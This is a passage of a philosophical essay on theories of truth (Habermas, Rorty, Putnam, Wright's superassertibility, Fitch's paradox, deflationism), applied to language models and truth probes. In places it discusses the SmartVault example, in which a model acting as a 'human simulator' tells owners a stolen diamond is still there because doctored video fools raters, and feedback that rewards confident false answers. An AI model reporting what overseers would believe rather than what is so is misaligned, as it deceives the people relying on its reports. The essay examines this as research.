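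### Who is competent to judge?

The word "rational" causes a separate problem. Nobody thinks a theorem of trigonometry needs the approval of three-year-olds, to use one of Rorty's examples. Cormick points out that Habermas allowed for this in his 1971 lectures by restricting the relevant agreement to that of "every other competent judge".

But Habermas then had to say who is competent. He wrote that the participants must be able to distinguish reliably between reality and appearance. In the dispute about the well, a competent chemist is presumably one who reports arsenic when it is there and not when it isn't, that is, one whose reports are usually true. A definition of truth that mentions competent judges would therefore already rely on the idea of truth.

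Habermas saw a circle here, though he described it differently. He thought people can decide who counts as an expert only by discussing it, but that the result of that discussion is worth something only if competent people take part.

The ideal speech situation was meant to avoid this circularity, because someone can check whether a discussion was fair without first deciding who is competent. Cormick replies that a fair procedure removes obstacles to good arguments but cannot produce good arguments if nobody has any. The villagers of 1700, for example, faced no such obstacles but still lacked good arguments.

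The phrase "the better argument" raises the same difficulty. If the better argument is the one that convinces the people present, the villagers had the better argument for a false conclusion. If it is the one more likely to lead to a true conclusion, Habermas has used truth to define truth. He could avoid this circularity by using standards that do not mention truth, such as fitting the observations and answering every objection so far. But the villagers' argument met those standards too, so meeting them seems to be evidence of truth rather than truth itself.

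### Habermas changes his mind

Habermas revised his view in an essay on Rorty in 1996 and then in the book *Wahrheit und Rechtfertigung* (1999), translated as *Truth and Justification*. He still held that a true statement would withstand every attempt to refute it in rational discussion, but he no longer thought that this makes it true. On his revised view, a factual statement is true because the objective world is as the statement represents it, and even arguments that "irresistibly convince us" may turn out to be wrong.

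On the new view, people can still settle a disputed claim only by giving reasons, so discourse remains the way to find out what is true. The philosopher Barbara Fultner had argued in 1996 that the original theory made more sense as an account of justification. Cormick agrees that this describes the change, but thinks the question of competence returns, because even if agreement only justifies a claim, Habermas still has to say whose agreement does so.

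Habermas did not go back to the correspondence theory. As Ueda explains, Habermas rejected the idea that the world comes already divided into facts that match people's sentences. He thought the world consists of objects and events, and that people can state facts about them only in some language. But the objects limit which claims people can sustain, whatever language they use.

Habermas also offered an explanation of why people think of truth as more than justification. A woman who drinks from a well relies completely on the water being safe, rather than treating its safety as a well-supported hypothesis. If she falls ill, she has to treat her belief as a claim that needs reasons. Once she and others have settled the question, they go back to relying on the answer. On this view, the ordinary notion of truth comes from action, where people run up against the world, and discussion repairs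 the beliefs that fail there.

Moral claims such as "The works ought to pay for clean water" are different because they do not describe an object that could be other than people think it is. Habermas therefore continued to define moral rightness by idealized consensus. For him, a moral norm is valid if everyone affected could accept, without coercion, the foreseeable consequences of people generally following it. He added that a person cannot work this out alone by imagining what others would accept, because a fully reasonable moral judgement requires actual discussion with them.

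On Habermas's later view, "Torture is wrong" is correct if speakers would agree on it under ideal conditions, but the truth of "Arsenic is poisonous" goes beyond such agreement. A dataset that labels both statements "true" therefore mixes two different properties.

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam made a similar change. In 1981 he held that truth is independent of justification here and now, but not of all justification. By the mid-1990s he had moved to a form of realism, partly because he could not see how anyone could tell that conditions for justification were ideal. They would have to stand outside every theory, which he thought impossible, or judge by their own theory, which would be circular.

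### Rorty: justification to an audience

Richard Rorty, an American philosopher who debated Habermas for many years, agreed that people can evaluate beliefs only by giving reasons to one another, but he saw no need for an ideal discussion. In 1979 he described truth as whatever "our peers will, *ceteris paribus*, let us get away with saying", a phrase he later admitted was provocative.

Rorty accepted that the world affects people. Knowles (2026) describes him as holding that language has causal relations to the world but no semantic ones. Arsenic makes people ill whatever they say about it, and their illness may change what they say. Rorty rejected a further relation, in which a sentence copies or fits reality.

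If the word "true" does not name such a relation, it must have some other use. Rorty found three:

- People use it to commend a statement, as in "so true!"
- They use it to generalize, as in "everything you said is true".
- They use it to caution, as in "what you said is justified, but it might not be true".

Rorty replaces the gap between truth and opinion with the cautionary use of "true." A villager in 1700 might say, "We have every reason to think the water is safe, but that may not be true." Rorty would take this as a reminder that some future audience might know more and persuade people like the villager to change their minds, rather than as a comparison of the villagers' belief with a standard beyond all audiences.

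This works for the example of the well, because chemists did come along. But a later audience is not necessarily a better one. If a war destroyed every laboratory and people forgot chemistry, a future village might again agree that the water was safe, and this would be no reason to doubt what chemists say now. So Rorty needs to distinguish better audiences from merely later ones. Since he cannot say that a better audience is closer to the truth, he can only call it better by the standards that he and his peers already have.

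Rorty's answer to Habermas's problem about competence was that people have to start from the beliefs they already hold. A surgeon does not justify an operation to Christian Scientists, because they share too few of her beliefs for a productive conversation. On this view, one's own community decides who counts as competent, and critics have accused Rorty of making truth relative to that community. He admitted that he alternated between reducing truth to justification and holding that there is very little to say about truth. The second position is less open to this charge, because it does not identify truth with what any audience accepts.

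The philosopher Huw Price thinks that Rorty overlooks one way people use the word "true", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Suppose chemists at two laboratories test the well and get different results. Both are sincere, followed proper procedure and have good evidence, so neither has broken a rule of honesty or justification. They still treat the disagreement as a sign that somebody has made a mistake. Price argues that they do so because they also hold themselves to a standard of truth, without which their differences "would simply slide past one another". This seems right about how people argue, and a pragmatist can accept it without adopting the correspondence theory.

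The views differ in how far people can be wrong:

| View | Could everyone alive now be wrong? | Could people still be wrong after an ideal discussion? |
|---|---|---|
| Habermas in 1973 | Yes | No |
| Habermas from 1999, on facts | Yes | Yes |
| Habermas from 1999, on moral norms | Yes | No |
| Rorty | Yes, in that a better audience might persuade them otherwise | He recognizes no final discussion, only further audiences |

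Rorty and the later Habermas agreed that people make the moral world rather than find it. In his review of *Truth and Justification*, Rorty (2003) wrote that they differed over whether to draw the same conclusion about science. Habermas wanted to keep a "justification-independent point of reference" for statements of fact, and Rorty thought that people could learn to do without one.

### A consensus theory for language models

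In *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, Arai and Tsugawa (2024) argue that a consensus theory of truth suits conversational language models best. They start from the work of Robert Brandom, an American philosopher influenced by Rorty. According to Brandom's inferentialism, a sentence gets its meaning from what it follows from, what follows from it and what it rules out. For example, "This is an apple" means what it does partly because people may infer from it that this is a fruit.

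Their argument about truth has roughly four steps:

1. A text-only model has contact with the world only through its training text, human feedback on its answers and the conversations it takes part in.
2. People can alter all of these at will, so nothing guarantees that the model represents the world.
3. Human feedback determines which answers are correct for the model to give.
4. Truth for the model is therefore established in its interaction with people, so a consensus theory fits it better than a correspondence theory.

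To support the second step, they imagine replacing every instance of "Apples are red" in the training text with "Apples are rainbow-colored". The model would then probably come to "believe" that apples are rainbow-colored.

The basic point holds, but more of the text might have to change than this suggests. The rest would still mention red apples in recipes, paintings and fairy tales, and a model trained on all of it might well keep describing apples as red. But someone determined enough could change those passages too.

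However, this is a point about evidence. A child whose parents gave her only doctored books would also believe that apples are rainbow-colored, and she would be wrong. Arai and Tsugawa write that people can distort the truths that reach a model, which makes sense only if those truths are distinct from what the model ends up with. The lack of a guarantee also does not show that a model fails to represent the world. Anyone can make a thermometer misread by holding a match to it, but a thermometer that people leave alone still shows the temperature.

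The third step relies on reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score r, and then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. For each comparison, the reward model's penalty is

−ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

where σ is the same sigmoid function that a probe uses. If the chosen answer scores 2 and the rejected one 0, the penalty is −ln σ(2), or about 0.13. If the scores are the other way round, it is −ln σ(−2), or about 2.13. Training therefore pushes the score of the chosen answer above that of the rejected one.

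The formula has no term for whether either answer is true. If raters choose a confident false answer over a hesitant true one, the reward model learns to score the false answer higher. Arai and Tsugawa are right that this makes human judgement the standard for training the model. But it is a standard for what the model should output, and raters also reward answers for being polite, clear or harmless. Raters may want the model to refuse to explain how to make a poison, but their approval does not make the refusal a true statement about poisons.

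So the fourth step does not follow. Feedback explains why a model gives its answers, and perhaps which answers count as correct by the rules of its training. But whether the water in Mill Lane is safe depends on what is in it, and the training process would look the same if the raters were wrong.

Arai and Tsugawa also describe truth in a way that conflicts with their conclusion. They say that when a model outputs "P is true", it only expresses a commitment to P, which is close to deflationism. But if calling a statement true adds nothing to asserting it, then "apples are rainbow-colored" is true only if apples are rainbow-colored, regardless of whether the raters approve of it.

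They get limited support from the philosophers they rely on. They classify Brandom's view as a consensus theory, but Kiryushchenko (2016) reports that Brandom took the objectivity of norms to be "something irreducible to social consensus". Brandom wanted to allow that a whole community could be mistaken, although critics doubt that he succeeded.

They also cite Habermas's *Truth and Justification*, where he criticizes Brandom for holding that the world has a conceptual structure of its own. They take this criticism to support their view that successful language use needs no such world. But in the same book Habermas also complains that Brandom fails to account for the constraints of a world that exists independently of speakers, and he gives up the consensus theory of factual truth.

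Even under the 1973 theory, raters' feedback would not count as the right kind of agreement. The raters choose between answers, often without discussing them with anyone. The model cannot refuse the training or demand reasons, and it is changed by rewards rather than arguments. In Habermas's terms, this is much closer to the manager's power over his employees than to an ideal speech situation. At most, the feedback records actual consensus among a particular group of people.

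Arai and Tsugawa extend their account to training in which models rate one another's answers without people. If agreement within such a group determined what was true, an error shared by all the models would count as true.

In the SmartVault example, raters who watch a doctored video will reward the answer that the diamond is still there. If their feedback determined the truth, the human simulator would be the truthful reporter and the direct translator would be wrong, even though the owners relying on the model would still have lost their diamond.

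## Formal problems for equating truth with ideal agreement

Peirce's theory, read as a definition, and Habermas's theory of 1973 both identify the true statements with those that people would accept under suitable conditions. They differ over what the conditions are. Let Q stand for the conditions, such as inquiry taken as far as it could go or a discussion among equals. Both theories then have the form:

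p is true if and only if people would accept p if conditions Q obtained.

Hilary Putnam proposed a version of this in his 1981 book *Reason, Truth and History*, where he called truth "an idealization of rational acceptability". He compared ideal conditions for judging a statement to frictionlessness in physics. Wright (2000), in *Truth as Sort of Epistemic*, writes that Putnam thought people could neither reach such conditions nor be certain of having come close enough.

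If truth is just acceptability under Q, then every statement must be true exactly when it is acceptable under Q, and a single exception refutes the theory. Buried secrets, facts whose evidence seems to be lost, may be exceptions, but a follower of Peirce can always hope that some trace survives. Logicians have found others that do not depend on missing evidence.

The p in the equation has to be a claim rather than a string of words. Alston (1979), in *Yes, Virginia, There Is a Real World*, considers the view that to assert "Lead melts at 327 degrees" is to say that this sentence would appear in the final scientific theory. The words might mean something else by then, so on this view anyone who asserted the sentence today would partly be predicting how English will be used.

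### Superassertibility

Crispin Wright's notion of superassertibility does without an ideal end point. It refers only to stages of inquiry, which are bodies of information that people could obtain. A statement p is superassertible if:

there is a stage s that warrants p, and every stage that extends s also warrants p.

In the village of 1700, the clear water and healthy drinkers warranted the claim that the well was safe. That claim was not superassertible, because an arsenic test would have removed the warrant. "The well is unsafe" is superassertible if the laboratory report warrants it and no amount of further information would remove that warrant.

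The order of "there is" and "every" in the definition matters. Suppose the definition required only that every stage have some extension that warrants p. If the evidence alternated forever between supporting p and supporting its denial, both would satisfy this definition.

The philosopher Glen Hoffmann considers superassertibility the most promising way to define truth as idealized warrant. Wright himself is more cautious. Wright (2001) argues that a few basic principles, including one close to the T-schema, fix the concept of truth, but that different properties may play the role of truth in different subjects. On this view, truth could consist in superassertibility for claims about what is funny but not for claims about arsenic.

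Edwards (1996), in *Anti-realist truth and concepts of superassertibility*, objects that many tests are not "sure fire" even under ideal conditions. Suppose an arsenic test gives the wrong answer one time in a hundred. A long run of wrong answers is very unlikely but possible, and it could remove the warrant for a true claim. Superassertibility requires warrant at "every stage", including the unlucky ones, so the claim would be true without being superassertible.

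The philosopher Timothy Williamson raised a similar worry about perception with Wright, who suggests that the equation may have to be about what people would accept in the great majority of cases. That deals with bad luck, but not with the problems below.

### The knowability paradox

Theories that tie truth to inquiry usually imply that every truth is knowable. In 1945 Alonzo Church, one of the founders of computer science, sent the logician Frederic Fitch a short proof that this leads to an absurd conclusion. Fitch published a version in 1963. Church had written as an anonymous referee, and his identity came to light only in 2005, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability* (2002).

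Suppose somebody melts down a jar of coins before anyone has counted them, and the number of coins was even. Then the statement "The number was even, and nobody ever knows that it was" is true, but nobody could have known that it is true. If someone had counted the coins, she would have known that the number was even, and the second half of the statement would have been false.

The proof generalizes this example. In it, Kp means "somebody at some time knows that p", ¬ means "not", and ◇ means "it is possible that".

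1. Assume that somebody could know any truth. For every p, if p, then ◇Kp.
2. Assume that there is a truth p that nobody ever knows: p and ¬Kp.
3. Line 2 states a truth, so by line 1 somebody could know it: ◇K(p and ¬Kp).
4. Suppose that somebody does know it: K(p and ¬Kp).
5. Anyone who knows two things together knows each of them: Kp and K¬Kp.
6. People can know only what is true, so K¬Kp implies ¬Kp. This gives Kp and ¬Kp, a contradiction.
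7. So nobody knows what line 4 supposes. Since lines 4 to 6 rely on nothing about the actual circumstances, nobody could know it in any circumstances: ¬◇K(p and ¬Kp).
8. This contradicts line 3, so anyone who keeps line 1 has to reject line 2, whatever p is. There is no truth that nobody ever knows.
9. Therefore, for every p, if p, then Kp. Somebody at some time knows each truth.

Hardly anyone believes line 9, since people leave many jars uncounted. Williamson sees the proof as an embarrassment for certain theories rather than a paradox. Others find it paradoxical that the modest claim that people could know every truth implies that they do know every truth.

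A defender of the equation could point out that it does not mention knowledge. As Wright notes, it also does not say that people could reach conditions Q, so it allows for truths that nobody is able to discover. But a similar example about belief is still a problem for the equation: "The number was even, and nobody ever rationally believes that it was." Under Q, people who came to believe the first half would realize that the second half was false, so they would not accept the whole statement. The equation therefore implies that the statement is not true, although it may well be true.

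### What the replies cost

Neil Tennant, a philosopher who defends the link between truth and knowability, limits line 1 to statements that people can know without contradiction. This excludes the statement in line 2, so line 3 no longer follows. Critics object that the only reason for this limit is to escape the proof. Tennant answers that philosophers accept similar exceptions elsewhere, and that the interesting question is whether anything is unknowable for reasons other than logic.

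The limit may also be too weak. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a proof by Berit Brogaard and Joe Salerno that does not use the excluded statement. Suppose again that p is true and nobody knows it. Somebody could know p, and if people who know something also know that they know it, somebody could know that p is known. If whatever people could know is true, as Tennant accepts for the relevant sense of "could", then p is known, which contradicts the supposition. Tennant can block this proof by denying that people who know something always know that they know it, as many philosophers do anyway.

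Michael Dummett, the British philosopher who did most to develop theories of this kind, applied the principle only to basic statements and explained the truth of compound statements through their parts. "The number was even, and nobody ever knows that it was" can then be true because both halves are true, even though nobody could know the whole. This restriction also exempts many compound statements that people can easily know. Tennant and Dummett both allow truths that nobody could accept under ideal conditions, so they give up ideal agreement as a general account of truth.

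Williamson pointed out in 1982 that someone who ties truth to knowability could change the logic instead. In intuitionistic logic, showing that a statement's denial leads to a contradiction is not enough to prove the statement, so the proof still reaches line 8, but line 9 no longer follows. Dummett later accepted this result willingly.

The melted coins are a problem even in intuitionistic logic, where line 8 still implies that if nobody ever knows p, then p is not true. Nobody ever knows that the number of coins was even, so it wasn't even. But nobody ever knows that it wasn't even, so that isn't true either. To avoid the contradiction, an intuitionist has to deny that there is any question that nobody ever answers, which is hard to believe when somebody has just melted the coins. She can still say that people don't answer every question, because in her logic this does not imply that there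 is a particular question they never answer.

Dorothy Edgington, another British philosopher, kept ordinary logic but changed what must be knowable. On her view, if something is true in the actual situation, someone in a possible situation could know that it is true in the actual one. For example, a woman who counts the coins in a jar could know that if she hadn't counted them, the number would still have been even and nobody would have known.

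Williamson objected that the woman needs to think about our situation in particular. She cannot pick it out with the word "actual", because she would be referring to her own situation, and nothing in ours affects her. Edgington later replied that the two situations can share a history until the woman decides whether to count. This works well for the coins, but it is less clear that every truth has a possible knower whose history overlaps with ours in the right way.

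### The conditional fallacy

Suppose someone defined "the room is empty" as "if a person entered the room and looked around, she would find nobody else there". This definition fails for a room that holds only a shy child who would run out as soon as anybody came in. The room is not empty, but a person who entered would find nobody else there. In 1978 the philosopher Robert Shope called this kind of mistake the conditional fallacy. It occurs when someone explains a fact by what would happen under conditions that would change the fact.

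The equation runs into this problem with the statement "Conditions Q do not obtain":

1. By the equation, this statement is true if and only if people would accept it if Q obtained.
2. If Q did obtain, people would accept only truths. This follows from the equation, which would apply in those circumstances too.
3. If Q obtained, the statement would be false, so people would not accept it.
4. The statement is therefore not true now.
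5. So conditions Q do obtain.

Anyone who accepts the equation could therefore prove by reasoning alone that inquiry has already reached its ideal limit. Saying that Q is impossible does not help, because on the standard treatment an "if" statement with an impossible condition is automatically true. People "would accept" every statement and its denial, so the equation makes them all true.

In 1982, the American philosopher Alvin Plantinga used the statement that Q does obtain in a related argument for the stronger conclusion that Q obtains necessarily. Since ideal conditions include a suitably placed thinker, he suggested that anyone who explains truth in this way should believe in God.

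Wright replies that a similar argument would cause problems for almost anyone. It seems obvious that a statement is true if and only if an omniscient being, if one existed, would believe it. Applying this equation to the statement "There is an omniscient being" proves that such a being exists. Even people who think truth has nothing to do with inquiry might accept the equation, so Wright attributes the problem to its form.

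In 1990 Putnam denied that he had ever meant one set of conditions to be ideal for judging everything. To judge whether there is a chair in his study, he wrote, he would need to be there in good light, with normal eyesight and a clear head, and look. This later version might seem to avoid the problem, because if different statements call for different conditions, nobody can automatically put "Q obtains" into the equation whose conditions are Q.

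Brogaard and Salerno (2005), in *Anti-realism, Theism and the Conditional Fallacy*, found a statement, r, that still causes trouble: "Conditions are ideal for determining whether some statement is true." If conditions were ideal for judging r, they would be ideal for judging at least one statement, so r would be true and people would accept it. By the equation, r is true now. The same reasoning applies in any possible circumstances, so there must always be thinkers in a position to judge something. It follows that a universe in which life never appeared is impossible, and nobody should be able to prove that from a theory of truth.

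### Wright's repair

Wright moves the condition to the front, so that it covers both sides of the equation:

| Version | What it says |
|---|---|
| Original | p is true if and only if people would accept p if Q obtained. |
| Repaired | If people judged p under Q, p would be true if and only if they accepted it. |

The repaired version compares what people would accept under Q with what would be true under Q, rather than what is true now. It gives the right result for "Conditions Q do not obtain", because under Q the statement would be false and people would reject it. It also handles "The number was even, and nobody ever rationally believes that it was". If people judged this under Q, they would either find that the number was odd or come to believe that it was even. Either way, the statement would be false and they would not accept it.

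As Wright acknowledges, the repaired version no longer defines truth. It does not determine whether a statement is true when Q does not hold, which is the situation people are in.

For many statements, one can recover the original equation by adding the assumption that the fact would be the same whether or not Q obtained. The amount of arsenic in the Mill Lane well does not depend on how carefully chemists study it. If they would find 40 micrograms per litre under ideal conditions, and their work would not alter the water, then the water contains that much now. But someone who adds this assumption already relies on there being a fact about the water before anyone studies it, so she cannot use the result to explain what it is for the water to contain that much arsenic.

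### The circularity dilemma

All these versions leave open what Q is. Suppose a defender describes Q without mentioning truth, as a year of work by trained chemists with clean bottles, calibrated instruments and no pressure from the metalworks. The chemists would probably be right about the well, but this isn't guaranteed, because their instruments might confuse arsenic with a substance nobody has thought of. The defender can add a check for that substance once someone identifies it, but there may be other sources of error that nobody has imagined, and she cannot list those.

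She could instead define Q as whatever conditions people need to get the right answer. The equation then cannot fail, but it means only that people who are guaranteed to be right about p would accept p exactly when it is true. Wright observes that even the most extreme realist could agree with this.

Peirce's idea of inquiry taken as far as it could go faces the same dilemma. If inquiry means following certain methods, such as observation and experiment, those methods might lead everyone to the same mistake. If it means following whatever methods would eventually correct every mistake, Peirce has defined inquiry in terms of truth.

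Alston argues that words such as "verify" and "evidence" can hide the same circularity. To verify a statement ordinarily means to show that it is true. People also need some idea of what would make a statement true before they can call evidence for it incomplete. For example, they regard a metal's malleability as only partial evidence that it is gold because they understand that something could be malleable without being gold.

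Wright looks for a middle way by requiring a description of good conditions that starts from what people ordinarily count as good conditions and adds whatever science discovers about sources of error, without the clause "and whatever else it takes". He claims that such a description exists for every statement and that its existence is part of the concept of truth, but not that anyone can always write it out in full.

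This claim rules out the possibility that a theory could meet every standard people could apply and still be false, so it needs an argument. Wright argues that rejecting it implies that people perceive only their own impressions and have to guess at what causes them. But someone can hold that people see chairs and wells directly and still doubt that every claim has conditions under which people could not go wrong. Wright leaves open whether his account extends to subjects where even the best evidence is indirect.

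### Putnam changes his mind

In the late 1970s Putnam argued that it makes no sense to suppose that a theory could meet every standard for accepting theories and still be false. His 1981 book gave this idea its best-known form. By 1990 he spoke instead of better and worse conditions for judging particular statements, and said only that truth does not "totally" outrun the possibility of justification. Wright reads this vagueness as a sign that Putnam was not satisfied with any exact formula.

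Putnam gave up the view in the early 1990s, partly because he was unsure how anyone could recognize ideal conditions, a doubt close to the circularity dilemma. In lectures published in 1994, he discussed Lizzie Borden, whom a Massachusetts jury acquitted in 1893 of murdering her father and stepmother. People may never establish whether she did it. Putnam now said that if the claim that she killed them with an axe is true, it is true simply because she did. He saw nothing mysterious in this, because nobody ever thought that people could identify every killer.

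Wright thinks Putnam conceded more than he needed to. A witness in the house would have been well placed to judge whether Borden was guilty, and the repaired equation does not require that anyone today could be in her position. So it can allow that no one can now find out whether Borden was guilty. This answers Putnam's example, but it does not restore his 1981 account, since the repaired equation does not define truth.

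### Where truth and ideal acceptance separate

Suppose that each of the following statements is true:

| Statement | Would people accept it under ideal conditions? |
|---|---|
| The number of coins was even. | Yes |
| The number was even, and nobody ever believes that it was. | No |
| Nobody is ever in ideal conditions. | No |
| Lizzie Borden killed her father and stepmother. | Yes, if the conditions can include having been in the house |
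| There are no intelligent extraterrestrials. | Disputed |

Truth and ideal acceptance differ most clearly for statements about what people do or don't find out. Better instruments and more time cannot help people discover that such a statement is true, because the discovery would make it false. These statements are a narrow class, but they are enough to show that truth and ideal acceptance are different properties. Someone who equates the two can treat these statements as exceptions, but then needs another account of what makes them true.

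Whether truth and ideal acceptance coincide for past events, such as the Borden murders or Churchill's sneezes, depends on when inquiry is allowed to start. They can coincide if we may imagine a witness at the scene, but not if every trace has gone and we allow only inquiry that people could carry out from now on. Peirce usually wrote about continuing inquiry, so the imagined witness departs from his theory rather than just clarifying it.

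Another of Putnam's examples is whether extraterrestrials exist. Nobody could search the whole universe, but Wright points out that people might settle the question by learning how life arises and how common the right conditions are. Truth and ideal acceptance would differ here if the universe did not contain enough information to answer the question, or if the best possible theory made extraterrestrials nearly certain and there happened to be none. Both seem possible, but a determined follower of Peirce can deny this, and no proof like Fitch's refutes her.

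For most everyday claims, such as that Paris is in France, none of these arguments separates truth from ideal agreement. If "The diamond has gone from the vault" were true, people would accept it under good enough conditions. They would not accept "The diamond has gone, and nobody will ever believe that it has" even under those conditions, although it would be true if someone stole the diamond and nobody ever believed it was missing.

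## Deflationism: no truth property to track

Deflationists can accept every counterexample to the ideal-agreement theories. For example, the sentence "The number of coins was even, and nobody ever believes that it was" is true if and only if the number was even and nobody ever believes that it was. On their view, that is all anyone can say about what its truth consists in.

The idea goes back at least to the German logician Gottlob Frege, who wrote in 1918 that "I smell the scent of violets" has the same content as "It is true that I smell the scent of violets". In 1927 Frank Ramsey made the same point, arguing that someone who says it is true that Caesar was murdered is only saying that Caesar was murdered. If they were right, it is not obvious why people need the word "true", or what researchers have found when they find a truth direction.

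### What the word "true" is for

Replacing each p in the T-schema with the same sentence produces an instance, such as "'The diamond is in the vault' is true if and only if the diamond is in the vault". The quotation marks on the left make a name for the sentence, which the speaker then uses on the right to talk about the diamond. Quine called the word "true" a device of disquotation because it cancels the quotation marks.

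A speaker who can quote a sentence can drop "is true" and lose nothing. She cannot do this if she doesn't know which sentences she is endorsing. Suppose a model answers 300 questions about the vault overnight, and an auditor who has checked the answers tells the owner, "Everything the model said about the vault was true." To pass this on without the word "true", the auditor would need something like this:

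If the model said that the diamond is on the pedestal, then the diamond is on the pedestal; if it said that the north door is locked, then the north door is locked; and so on for everything it could have said.

A logician could write "for every p, if the model said that p, then p". Ordinary English has no good way to say this, because words such as "it" and "something" stand in for nouns, while the last p stands in for a whole sentence. The word "true" solves the problem by letting a speaker use a noun phrase, as in "whatever the model said is true". If the speaker later learns that the model said "The north door is locked", she can conclude that the north door is locked.

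### Horwich and Field

The British philosopher Paul Horwich argues in his book *Truth* (second edition, 1998) that the word "true" exists "solely for the sake of a certain logical need", the one that the auditor has. He calls his version of deflationism minimalism. It applies to propositions, which are what sentences express. "Snow is white" and its French translation, for example, express the same proposition. The theory consists only of the instances of "The proposition that p is true if and only if p". Nobody can write down all of these, because there are infinitely many, but a person understands "true" if she is ready to accept any instance she meets.

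Horwich thinks grammar misleads people into expecting somebody to discover what truth consists in. "Is true" looks like "is magnetic", and physicists did discover what magnetism consists in.

The philosopher Anil Gupta objects that a list of separate instances does not explain general facts about truth. For example, the list does not imply that only propositions are true, or even that the Moon is not true. Christopher Hill replaced the list with a single general principle, but the principle relies on an unusual kind of quantifier that some critics find unintelligible.

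The philosopher Hartry Field applies "true" to sentences instead, so he does not have to say what propositions are. On his view, called disquotationalism, calling a sentence true has the same content for a speaker as the sentence itself. *Against Disquotation*, which criticizes the view, quotes him as writing that to call "Snow is white" disquotationally true "is simply to call snow white".

### The gap without the word

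The first half of the sentence "People would say that the diamond is there, but it is not" is about people, and the second half is about a diamond. The sentence doesn't contain "true", "fact" or "corresponds", and anyone who knows what diamonds are can understand it. A deflationist can therefore describe exactly what goes wrong when a human simulator answers questions about the vault.

A deflationist needs "true" or "false" only to generalize. "Some of what people would say is false" is short for a very long list of alternatives: either people would say that the diamond is there and it is not, or they would say that the well is safe and it is not, and so on. As Bar-On and Simmons explain in *Deflationism*, Field treats the claim that some truths will always lie beyond our evidence in the same way, as a list of alternatives of the form "p, and we will never have reason to believe p". Deflationism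 therefore avoids the problem that buried secrets pose for Peirce's definition.

For a dataset of sentences about cities, researchers can also state a probe's accuracy without the word "true", by comparing each score with a city's location. A perfect probe gives "Paris is in France" a positive score if and only if Paris is in France, gives "Lima is in Chile" a positive score if and only if Lima is in Chile, and so on through the dataset.

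However, deflationism does not make the labels more reliable. A labeller who writes "true" beside "Sevastopol is in Ukraine" is in effect asserting that Sevastopol is in Ukraine. A labelled dataset is therefore a list of what its makers assert and deny, and people can assert that a diamond is in a vault when it isn't.

### What could a truth direction be?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the idea that truth has no nature by comparing two truths. Caracas is the capital of Venezuela because of the country's political history, and the earth revolves around the sun because of the physics of the solar system. These explanations are unrelated, so no shared explanation accounts for why both statements are true. Mammals, by contrast, share an ancestry that explains why they are all mammals. Truths are more like games, since chess and catch are both games but not for any common reason.

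Deflationism seems to leave a neural network with nothing to detect. A network can learn to recognize mammals because they share features, such as fur, that come from their common ancestry. But "Lima is in Peru" and "Lima is in Chile" are equally good English, and only Lima's location makes the first true and the second false. A network that learned to pick out the true one would have learned something about Lima, which would not help it with sentences about prime numbers.

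A deflationist can reply that the common element is in the model. A teacher marking a history paper and a chemistry paper puts the same tick beside each right answer to record that she accepts it, even though the answers have no subject matter in common. Similarly, a model might compare a sentence about Lima with what it has stored about Peru, and a sentence about primes with what it has stored about arithmetic, and record both results along the same direction in its activations.

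Such a record would help a model predict some text. For instance, someone who has just written a false sentence in a textbook exercise is likely to correct it in the next sentence, so a model that registers the error can better predict what follows. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) argues that because tracking truth is useful in so many contexts, researchers should take seriously the idea that models represent truth, as they represent colour. *Still no lie detector for LLMs* likewise argues that we should expect systems to track truth in many contexts because this helps them achieve other goals.

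A deflationist can agree with both. She would take "the model tracks truth" to mean that, for a wide range of statements, the model accepts that p if p and rejects it if not. For this, the model must have learned about Lima from text about Lima and about primes from text about primes, but Lima and primes need not have anything in common.

On this account, "acceptance direction" would be a better name than "truth direction", because a model can accept something false. The SmartVault raises three separate questions: whether the diamond is there, whether the AI accepts that it is there, and whether the AI predicts that people would say it is there. The owners could answer the second with a probe that detects the AI's acceptance, and that is the answer they want if the AI understands the vault better than they do.

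But a state that counts as acceptance should also influence what the model does, just as a person who accepts that a bridge is unsafe takes another route. Ghosh (2026) tested this in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them* by asking models from four families to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. The models then said that 41 to 89 per cent of the falsehoods believed in 1500 were true, compared with 3 to 6 per cent without the persona, and the truth probes' readings shifted too.

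When Ghosh removed the truth directions from the activations, the persona's effect on the answers shrank by at most 13 per cent. A probe placed where the model generates its answer had correlations of 0.82 to 0.94 with the answers, but it accounted for only 1 to 18 per cent of the effect. So the directions correlated with the answers but did little to produce them.

This counts against the claim that these directions represent what the model accepts. The shift is also a problem for this claim, since an actor who plays a scholar of 1500 does not come to share the scholar's beliefs. The directions may instead represent what the current speaker in the text would accept. However, Ghosh tested only linear probes and is less certain about the mechanism than about the effect. A model might also store the same information in several places, in which case removing one copy would change little.

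### Translation comes first

Field accepts that the basic notion of truth in his version of deflationism covers only sentences that the speaker understands, a restriction that matters for reading a model's internal states. When a speaker calls a sentence true, she means that it is true as she understands it. Bar-On and Simmons give the example of someone who speaks no Russian but believes, on the authority of others, that Dmitri is always right, and says, "What Dmitri says is true." If calling a sentence true has the same content as the sentence, she has to understand Dmitri's sentence to understand her own, but she doesn't understand his.

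A person has to translate an activation into English before she can apply the T-schema to it. She can put a list of 4,096 numbers between quotation marks and write "is true if and only if" after it, but she needs an English sentence to complete the instance, and the schema doesn't specify which one. If she knows that a certain activation means that the diamond is on the pedestal, she can call the activation correct if and only if the diamond is on the pedestal.

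Most truth probes avoid this problem because researchers give the model English sentences and label them. The problem arises when researchers want to know about something the model has represented but nobody has put into words. In the SmartVault, a certain state might occur whenever the camera shows a diamond on the pedestal, and in every training case the diamond is also there. One translator might translate the state as "The diamond is on the pedestal" and another as "The camera shows a diamond on the pedestal". The T-schema works equally well with either translation, so it can't help anyone choose between them.

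A deflationist therefore needs an account of what makes a translation correct. Many philosophers would say that a correct translation has the same truth conditions as the original, meaning that the same circumstances would make both true. Bar-On and Simmons argue that a deflationist cannot explain meaning this way without circularity, because she already explains a sentence's truth through its meaning. She can instead appeal to how the model uses the state, including what causes it and which other states and actions it leads to.

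This might be enough to tell the two translations apart. If the AI sends a guard to search for the diamond after a theft that the camera missed, it is using some other state to track the diamond. But critics doubt that facts about use can fix meaning without bringing in truth conditions. Bar-On and Simmons point out that someone who understands a sentence and knows all the relevant facts about the world can tell whether it is true, and they ask how knowing only its use could enable her to do that. Deflationism removes the need for a theory of truth here, but it leaves more for the theory of meaning to explain.

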